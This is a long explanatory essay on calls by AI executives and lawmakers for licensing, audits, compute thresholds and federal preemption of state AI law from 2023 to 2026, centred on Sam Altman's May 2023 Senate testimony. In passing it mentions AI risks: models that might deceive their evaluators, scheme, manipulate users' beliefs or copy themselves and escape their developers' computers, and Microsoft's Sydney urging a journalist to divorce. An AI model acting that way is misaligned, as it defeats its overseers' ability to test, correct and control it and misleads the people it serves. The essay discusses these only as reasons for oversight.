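# AI Executives' Calls for Licensing and National Regulation, 2023 to 2026

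## What an AI licence is and what the alternatives are

An AI licence is a public authority's permission to train or release an AI model where the law forbids doing so without it. The idea became prominent in American politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licences. OpenAI later opposed a safety bill in California, argued against prior government approval and asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules. Whether these positions contradict one another depends on what each proposal would have required companies to do, since "AI regulation" can mean anything from a company's published promise to a government's power to ban a product. Most of the proposals concern frontier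 models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

### Why a developer might ask for rules

Some researchers and executives fear losing control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against its developers' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A company that shares this fear cannot solve the problem alone. If it holds a model back for another six months of testing, competitors who do not slow down take its customers and investors, and one of them may release an equally dangerous model anyway. No one with authority checks the company's own judgement that a model is safe enough, even though the company has a large financial stake in that judgement. A rule that binds every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, and a regulator would check the company's judgement.

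In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

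A cynic would say that AI executives ask only for rules they expect to survive. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it ought to restrain, can happen without bribery. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, says capture is more likely when an agency knows much less than the companies it supervises. The paper also notes that even an expert regulator can end up increasing the power of incumbents.

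### The four parts of a licence

Licences are common in dangerous industries. In the United States, nobody may run a commercial nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The maker of a new drug may not sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Any such scheme must specify who needs a licence, what the applicant must show, who decides, and what happens when a licence is refused or withdrawn.

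Who needs an AI licence depends partly on when it is required. *Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes a deployment licence, which a developer needs before releasing a model widely, from a development licence, which it needs before training one. The deployment licence resembles drug approval. The argument for requiring a development licence as well is that a model can do damage before its release, because thieves can copy it and the company's own staff may already be using it. American law places similar controls on some other research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

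It is harder to specify what the applicant must show. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval rules for frontier AI might work, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would make a licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Those are procedures, and a careful company with a dangerous model could follow all of them. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman in 2023, went further. According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing, he favoured a body like the FDA, to which a developer would have to prove that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. That seems the better standard, but drug regulators can use clinical trials to judge whether a drug meets it. AI had no equivalent in 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that the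 field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests.

Altman and Marcus both asked for a new agency with expert staff to make licensing decisions. Under the charter scheme that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026, Congress would approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve them for smaller companies. Each charter would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The scheme is a framework and has not yet been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

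Refusing a licence keeps a model off the market, but withdrawing one may not remove a model already released, so the comparison with drugs and reactors is weaker here. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are already on other people's computers. Withdrawing the licence at that point achieves very little. Meta offered researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

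Supporters of licensing admit that it has drawbacks. *Frontier AI Regulation* would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether government could operate disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Its companion brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that setting up the agency and the licence criteria would take months, if not years, and that the result might consolidate market power among a handful of rich companies. The brief adds that many of the same worries apply to the milder instruments.

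### From promises to permission

The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strictest. Liability comes last because it works on a different principle: it acts after harm.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a promise that it chose to make | No |
| Registration | Tell the authority that a model exists, without needing its permission | No |
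| Disclosure | Publish or file information such as safety plans, test results and incidents | No |
| Independent audit | Let an outside body check whether it meets a stated standard or follows its own safety plan | Not through the audit itself |
| Mandatory evaluation | Have the model tested for dangerous capabilities | Only if the law attaches that power to the test |
| Licence | Wait for permission before training or releasing the model | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
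| Liability | Pay for harm that the model has caused | No |

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before certain models could be released, which the economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to FDA review, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order that Trump signed in June created a voluntary scheme instead. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, but those that decline may still release their models. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirements.

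Mandatory evaluation is the instrument whose strength is hardest to judge from its name. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill under which the Department of Energy would test for loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior", among other dangers. A bad test result has no consequence unless another clause sets one. A company that endorses "mandatory testing" can therefore mean either a report that is simply filed or something close to a licence.

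The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest example of how much a law can do without licensing AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would require large developers to register with a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain an outside assessor with access to unredacted records. The assessor would go beyond an ordinary compliance audit and judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The bill would require licences for assessors but not for models.

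The bill nevertheless allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order can last 45 days, and then a final order 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. A licensing law would bar release until officials approved the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows release unless the Secretary intervenes. If the developer demands a hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. An understaffed agency would therefore delay every developer under a licensing law but hardly affect any under the FRONTIER Act.

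Anthropic's own draft bill would make it harder for the government to halt a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do it, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts.

Liability lets the developer decide whether to release a model and can make it pay afterwards if the model causes harm. The prospect of paying can make a company careful, but it works less well for the largest disasters, which may cost more than the company owns and which no payment can undo. Lawmakers can also remove liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

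### Where the law draws its line

A law on frontier models must define which models it covers. It can use a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model, or a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, such as helping to make a biological weapon. According to Pillsbury, Altman told the senators in 2023 that he thought a capability threshold would be more effective.

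Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶. Developers can count compute and can estimate it before training begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws rely on this imperfect measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. The imperfection is serious because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly calls compute a very imperfect proxy.

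The proxy also decays. Suppose the legal line is 10²⁶ operations and a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶. The law covers it. Suppose next that algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, so that the same capability takes a third of the calculations. An equally capable model now needs

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is below the line, and the law no longer reaches it. Nothing about the danger has changed. At that steady rate the escape does not even take the full year: the requirement has halved, and so reached the line, after about seven and a half months.

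A regulator would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous value every year to keep covering models with this capability. The FRONTIER Act lets its under secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although the bill also requires the under secretary to take gains in algorithmic efficiency into account. One reason to raise the threshold is that more unremarkable models will pass 10²⁶ as chips get cheaper, and a law aimed at the frontier should stop covering them. But such a law will increasingly cover different models from one that tracks a fixed level of danger, which is what the bill's wording calls for. One fix is to count "effective compute", an alternative measure that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers. It adjusts raw operations for algorithmic progress, so the model trained with less compute in the example would still score 2 × 10²⁶,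 but measuring that progress is much harder than counting operations.

Capability thresholds do not decay in this way, since a model that can help design a pathogen remains over the line however little compute its developer used to train it. Their weakness is that someone must test the model to find out whether it crosses the line. The tests cannot be complete until the model exists, and *Frontier AI Regulation* raises the possibility that a model might deceive its evaluators about what it can do. Officials can also keep a capability threshold secret. The June 2026 executive order relies on a classified benchmark of cyber skills to decide which models count as "covered". It is sensible to use compute to select models for closer examination, and evaluations to inform the decision about them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise argues against using compute figures directly to make high-stakes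 decisions, and refusing a licence would surely be such a decision.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

States also write AI laws, which a national rule could displace. This displacement is called federal preemption, and its forms have very different effects. If Congress required one independent audit of each frontier developer per year and a state required one every six months, the form of preemption would determine whether the state's requirement still applied.

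If the federal law is a floor, states may set stricter rules, and the developer must also complete the state's second audit. If it is a ceiling, they may not, so the six-month rule no longer applies and one audit a year is enough everywhere. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The state could not enforce its six-month rule during the ban, and if Congress had passed the moratorium without the yearly audit, the developer would not need an audit at all.

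Congress has considered all three. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required federal audits and disclosure during that time. Their FRONTIER Act, as introduced the following month, would set a ceiling on state rules for the subjects it covers, which are risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It defines auditing broadly enough to include any state requirement for "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. The bill would therefore prevent states from licensing models on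 catastrophic-risk grounds without creating a federal licence.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 Trahan was reworking the bill into a floor, which would displace only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported arguments from both sides at a panel that day. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected that a freeze would leave states unable to respond to new dangers.

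With a federal floor, somebody has to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. If federal law requires one audit a year, a state law that requires two is plainly stricter. It would be much harder to rank a state law that required an audit only every two years but let the auditor test the model itself, when the federal auditor reads documents. A court would probably have to decide.

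## What OpenAI asked the Senate for in May 2023

Sam Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. State law hardly came up. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model, in March. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT, in an imitation of his voice made by software trained on his Senate speeches.

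Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), also records his summary of their message: "stop me before I innovate again". He was thinking of social media. Congress had shielded online platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts to help a young industry grow, and Durbin was unhappy with the result.

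An Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried that day led with Altman's statement that government intervention would be "critical". His specific request is harder to determine because he described it differently in his written testimony, his opening statement, his replies to senators and the answers he sent them in June.

### From "licensing or registration" to a licence

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". OpenAI's website dates it 22 June, but the statement's footnotes cite pages consulted on 14 and 15 May, so he evidently prepared it for the hearing.

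In his written testimony, Altman asked for licensing or registration. Registration alone would not have let the government stop a release, but Congress could have passed a registration law and fairly claimed to have done what he asked.

The rest of the written proposal was also mild. Altman wanted "incentives for full compliance" but did not name any. The government would help set up a process for experts and organisations to write and update the safety standards. He wanted policymakers to consider how to apply licensing worldwide, possibly with some oversight shared between governments. The written proposal did not mention a new American agency.

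In his spoken testimony, Altman no longer mentioned registration. He told the subcommittee that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements", again for both the development and the release of models above a capability threshold. The proposed requirements were now stricter, but he presented them more tentatively, changing "should consider" to "might consider" and offering the idea as an example.

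Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then got Altman to commit to much more. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether the tools Altman was creating should need a licence too. Altman said yes and added, "We've been calling for this." Graham asked about an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one. When Graham proposed that the agency should be able to take a licence away, to give companies an incentive to behave well, Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

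Judging by the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Graham therefore deserves a good deal of the credit for the proposal that made Altman's testimony famous. Marcus had already suggested a Cabinet-level organisation for AI in reply to Durbin, and Graham brought up revoking licences. A witness can agree to a friendly senator's leading questions without having thought the policy through. John Kennedy's question a little later is a better test because he let the witnesses come up with their own answers.

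### The three-point plan

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He then asked for two or three rules that each witness would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman's answer had three parts:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could withdraw the licence, and it would make sure that developers met safety standards.
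2. The standards would concentrate on dangerous capabilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, and Altman's example was a test of whether it can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the stated thresholds, so that the judgement would not rest with the company or the agency alone.

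This is a real licensing scheme, and Altman volunteered it. The agency could refuse a license, the tests would give it grounds to do so, and the auditors would make it harder for a company to evaluate its own work. He also suggested that auditors could check a model's percentage scores on particular questions, which implies a pass mark.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and said he would happily recommend other people. An agency that fills its senior posts from an industry's recommendations is at obvious risk of being captured by that industry.

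### Which models would need a licence

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for a technology with so many uses. She mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread online. Altman favoured requiring labels on generated images, and Hirono replied that Congress did not need "an entire licensing scheme" for that. He agreed, and said licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), "not for what these models are capable of today". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman did not know how long it would take to get there.

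GPT-4 and ChatGPT would therefore have carried on without a licence. Altman also told Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who was the subcommittee's senior minority member, that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. So the scheme would have constrained OpenAI very little at first. But OpenAI would probably have been among the first companies to need a licence once the threshold took effect, and exempting current models makes sense if the danger lies in future ones. OpenAI could have asked for this exemption because it feared AGI or because it wanted to look responsible without accepting much regulation.

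Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would need to define what it covered and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest threshold to set was one based on the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He added that the threshold would have to change, and might have to come down as developers discovered more efficient algorithms. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act of 2026 would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

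Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Models below it could proceed "with a different framework", so that the law would not hold back start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community. When Ossoff pressed him to name the capabilities, Altman asked to send a considered answer later, but he gave two examples, the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

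Altman's persuasion example fits poorly with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited an unpublished study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If influencing someone's beliefs is enough to require a licence, GPT-4 arguably needed one already. Altman was improvising at a senator's request, so it would be unfair to read his words as a draft statute, but the exchange shows how easily a capability threshold can cover models it was meant to exclude.

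Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability itself or only its use. Altman wanted limits on both what a released model is able to do and what it actually does. Under a limit on capability, a developer could break the law by releasing a model that nobody had yet misused.

### The dangers of an agency

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and needed a commission to do it. He asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said an agency might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", or impose a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. He accepted that small developers would still have to comply with some rules, since a smaller model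 can also do great harm.

Marcus agreed with all of this and also warned of regulatory capture. He feared a regime that resembled "greenwashing", in which the paperwork would keep small companies out and nothing else would really change.

Altman's exemption for small developers addresses only part of that worry. It protects a start-up that stays below the threshold, but a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI has to cross it and then needs permission from an agency that OpenAI already knows how to deal with. Any threshold based on danger would have this effect, even if it were proposed in good faith, so the risk to competition is not by itself evidence of an intent to exclude competitors.

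Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the concentration of power in a few companies. According to Senate Judiciary Committee records, Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to make the most advanced models, and that this had "benefits and danger". One benefit, he said, was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. He also wanted enough companies to give consumers a choice, and he called for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". Inspectors can examine five companies more thoroughly than five hundred, though a cynic could read his remark about the small number of companies as self-serving.

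Blumenthal, a former state attorney general and federal prosecutor, was more worried about staff and money. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but without resources and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every regulatory success. An understaffed licensing agency might delay every developer, and it might also simply accept a company's account of its own product. In either case, a company with a large policy staff would probably do better than its rivals.

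### What IBM and Marcus wanted instead

Montgomery's request was quite different from Altman's, though Durbin had spoken as though the companies were making a single one. IBM's "precision regulation" would govern particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that posed the greatest risk to people. Companies would tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the system's impact, including how it performed on tests for bias. For an algorithm used in elections, for example, Montgomery wanted disclosure of the data behind it and how well it worked.

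Graham asked her whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said. She was less definite about licences, saying that some of these tools might need one. Her main argument was that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and Congress should not delay action on present harms while it designed a new institution. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she conceded the point. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency, she said "absolutely".

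Hirono identified the weakness in regulating AI by use. The same model can write a joke or material for election fraud, and its developer does not know in advance which a user will ask for. Rules on uses work best when an identifiable organisation uses AI for a known purpose, such as a bank deciding on loans. They give a regulator little to do about a general-purpose model that helps an unidentified user make a biological weapon, because by then the use is already a crime.

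Marcus was a much harsher witness. He said that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'", and that OpenAI had drifted from its founding mission and was now largely beholden to Microsoft, its main investor. He told Kennedy he wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any product reached 100 million people, an agency that would keep monitoring products afterwards and could recall them, and public funding for research into trustworthy AI.

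Marcus wanted qualified outside scientists to examine a developer's case that its product was safe. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and write code. Somebody had built it a few weeks after OpenAI released its ChatGPT plugins. Marcus thought an external agency should require reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like that.

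Altman and Marcus both told the senators they favoured licensing. Altman would have required a licence for models above a capability threshold, which he placed somewhere beyond GPT-4. Marcus cared at least as much about how many people a product would reach. He was already alarmed by chatbots on the market, including Microsoft's Sydney, which had advised a journalist to get a divorce. A review triggered by the number of users could have applied to OpenAI's existing business, which makes it the more demanding proposal in the short run.

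### Hawley's case for lawsuits

Hawley did not trust an agency to regulate AI. He said that in his experience agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the pattern for a hundred years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested that Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or in a class action, and gave the example of people who had received false medical or election information.

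Altman seemed puzzled. "Can't people sue us?" he asked. Hawley explained that no federal law guaranteed such a right specifically for harm from generative AI. Altman thought other laws already allowed lawsuits over harmful technology, but if the question was whether clearer laws and consumer protections would be good, he said, "I would say definitely yes." He was answering a milder question than the one Hawley had asked, because clearer laws would not necessarily give injured users a new right to sue.

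Marcus said the proposal would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and would be too slow, because a case can take ten years or more. He did not want to rule out litigation as one tool among several. Hawley replied that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before a court rules, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

Hawley is right that the threat of lawsuits can influence companies before anyone is harmed. Private lawsuits also avoid his main objection to agencies, since thousands of potential claimants are harder to capture than one regulator. But in all his examples, the victim survived and could identify the product responsible. Altman's examples for licensing were a novel biological agent and a model that copies itself and escapes, which may leave no survivors to bring a lawsuit. The two proposals address different harms, and Congress could have adopted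 both.

Durbin followed up on liability in writing, and Altman (2023) replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*. He wrote that responsibility should be shared between AI services, the companies that build on them and the users, according to the choices each controls. A court might ask whether the developer had "clearly stipulated allowed/disallowed usages" and whether the user had ignored the rules. He argued that overly strict liability would push companies to restrict what their products could do, while overly lax liability would let them profit at society's expense. This is reasonable, but it would also help a developer with detailed terms of use shift blame to a user who broke them.

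### Marcus and Blumenthal on sincerity

Towards the end of the hearing Marcus, who had been criticising OpenAI, vouched for Altman. Sitting next to him, Marcus said, he could see that "his sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically", in a way that television did not convey. The compliment carries some weight because it came from a critic, but it covered only Altman's fears about AI. Altman could sincerely hold those fears and still prefer the remedy that best suited OpenAI.

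Blumenthal closed by contrasting the witnesses with other industries. Many industries tell Congress, "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", he said, and then it turns out that "it's every rule, in fact, that they don't like". He told the witnesses that he sensed a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic".

He could not test that impression in May 2023, because the subcommittee was discussing ideas rather than specific clauses that a senator could ask Altman to accept or reject. When Altman next appeared at a major Senate hearing on AI, two years later, Tech Policy Press reported a "notable shift in posture" from his earlier embrace of regulation.

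### The June answers and what stayed open

Altman's written answers of 22 June showed the first signs of retreat, or perhaps only of vagueness. Kennedy had asked him at the hearing for details of the tests, and then asked in writing for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman sent the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks, and described how the company made its decisions. Models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors went to an internal safety board, while small changes to existing models got fewer tests.

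OpenAI had no fixed pass mark. It would "sometimes set specific targets", such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that it believed was safe enough. A regulator could not use this standard to refuse a licence, because the standard is the company's own confidence, though it may well be a sensible way for engineers to decide, given how immature the tests were.

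Altman gave Kennedy and Durbin the same text, word for word, on what Congress should do. It supports "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. This is firmer than the written testimony, which used "or" instead of "and". But the text does not mention a new agency, the power to withdraw a licence or independent audits, which made up most of the three-point plan. Licence holders "could be required to" assess risks before release and adopt up-to-date safeguards. Like the conditions in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, these are procedures and do not set a standard that a model must meet.

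Altman's letter did not ask for the agency, but that does not mean he had withdrawn the idea, and he did not disown anything he had said in May. However, Durbin had asked which specific regulations Altman supported, so the letter was the natural place to ask for the agency if it had been central to his thinking.

He acknowledged that the proposal left open how "precisely" to define the models that would need a licence and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. The hearing produced no compute figure and only two sample capabilities, one of them doubtful. Legislators would have had to settle the threshold before they could tell how many companies the law would cover.

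The agency's power over training was just as unclear. Both of Altman's prepared statements covered the development of models as well as their release. He spoke to Kennedy of tests that a model must pass "before it can be deployed". But when Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and said that what mattered was safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Since a model cannot be tested before it exists, he may have meant that a developer should have to show good results from its previous model, or an adequate safety plan for the next one, but he did not explain. Only a licence that covered training would have given officials the power to stop OpenAI's most important projects before they began.

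Altman did not say whether Congress should override state laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, regretted in passing that the country had no federal preemption for online privacy. Marcus, arguing for global coordination, warned that companies might have to train separate models if Missouri and California adopted different rules. Altman echoed Marcus's support for something global but did not address his point about states. No senator asked Altman whether California should be free to require its own licence if Congress did nothing.

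## How other companies and Congress took up licensing in 2023

Nine days after Altman testified, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), which endorsed his call for licensing, supported a new regulator to carry it out, and gave far more detail than he had. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, so its endorsement was not independent. Other large companies mostly favored other approaches. In September, two senators wrote their own licensing framework, which was stricter than Altman's proposal in ways that mattered to OpenAI.

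### Microsoft's licences for models and data centres

Microsoft thought regulation should follow the layers in which the industry builds AI. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's software for deciding on mortgages. Microsoft considered existing law mostly sufficient there, since a bank that may not discriminate by race still may not do so when it uses AI. Below the applications are the powerful models and the data centres that train and run them, and Microsoft wanted new licences for both.

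The model licence would cover a small number of "highly capable" models. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and moving to a capability threshold once researchers could define one. That is a sensible answer to Ossoff's question about what a law should cover, because Congress would not have to wait for the better measure. Applicants would notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, have both their own staff and outside experts test the model, and keep monitoring it after release.

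The blueprint is less clear about whether the regulator could forbid a company from training a model. Its text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" one, but a summary chart shows safety requirements before release and then a licence for deployment.

The data-centre licence was the more original idea. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place (the Iowa system had more than 10,000), and a regulator can find a building much more easily than software. Licensed operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and developers of powerful models would have to use licensed centres. Operators might also report unusually large uses of computing power and, for sensitive uses, check their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These rules would make it hard for a developer that ignored the model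 licence to find anywhere to train.

Microsoft rents out data centres, and it could afford to meet such standards more easily than a new competitor could. In its blueprint, Microsoft answers this concern by saying that developers would have several suppliers to choose from and could build their own licensed centres. The proposal would also have put Microsoft's cloud business under a regulator, which Altman's three-point plan would not have done.

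Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in a speech that the new agency would need to define which models required a licence, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* Microsoft offered to share its expertise to help governments set the threshold. A new agency would need such help, but the companies giving it would be advising on whether they and their competitors needed licences.

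### What the other companies wanted

Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. A Google paper of May 2023 urged governments to "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes", and Microsoft quoted it with approval. The two companies agreed that existing regulators should oversee applications of AI, but Microsoft also wanted a new agency for the models themselves. In comments to the Commerce Department in June, Google favoured a central source of technical advice, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with existing regulators making decisions in their own fields. A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would, but no existing regulator is the obvious one to oversee a general-purpose model.

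IBM became more opposed to licensing over the summer. In May, Montgomery had not ruled out licences entirely, but in September IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing outright. He wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI and support open development.

Meta had the most to lose from licensing because in July 2023 it released Llama 2, a language model whose weights people could download and run on their own computers. Meta argued that openness lets outside researchers find and fix faults and spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was a prominent critic of both licensing and the fears of human extinction that some supporters of licensing cited.

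Amodei of Anthropic came closer to Altman's position. He told Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chips to trained models, and to fund NIST's work on measuring AI systems. He also wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts. His proposal did not centre on a licence, but it would work much like one if officials decided whether a model had passed.

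Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, was more sceptical about the danger. William Dally, its chief scientist, told the subcommittee in September that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licences but wanted AI tools to be available to everyone.

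| Company | Position on licensing frontier models in 2023 | Preferred oversight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In favour, above a capability threshold beyond GPT-4 | A new agency |
| Microsoft | In favour, with licences for data centres too | A new agency for models, existing ones for applications |
| Anthropic | Wanted models to pass tests before release | Outside testing and auditing, with more money for NIST |
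| Google | Did not ask for licences | Existing agencies with central technical advice |
| IBM | Against | Existing agencies and rules on risky uses |
| Meta | Chief AI scientist against | Open release, with outside researchers examining models |
| Nvidia | Open to licences for AI services in high-risk sectors | Mainly existing laws for each sector |

### The technical case for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, set out the technical case more fully than any company had. Four of its 24 contributors listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. The others included academics and policy researchers. According to a note on the first page, the contributors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper is therefore poor evidence of any company's policy, though it shows what some staff at these companies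 considered reasonable.

The argument starts from three problems with frontier models. A model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect and has not detected. Released models are hard to safeguard reliably. Capabilities spread quickly through theft, leaks and imitation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from Meta's LLaMA model, although later research found that their method did not match the larger model's capabilities. A law that applied only once a hospital or bank used a model would come too late to deal with much of this.

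The paper proposed starting with safety standards that companies, researchers and consumer representatives would develop together and that could later become law. Regulators would also need to know what developers were doing, and could find out through registration, reporting duties, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Governments could start on both tasks immediately.

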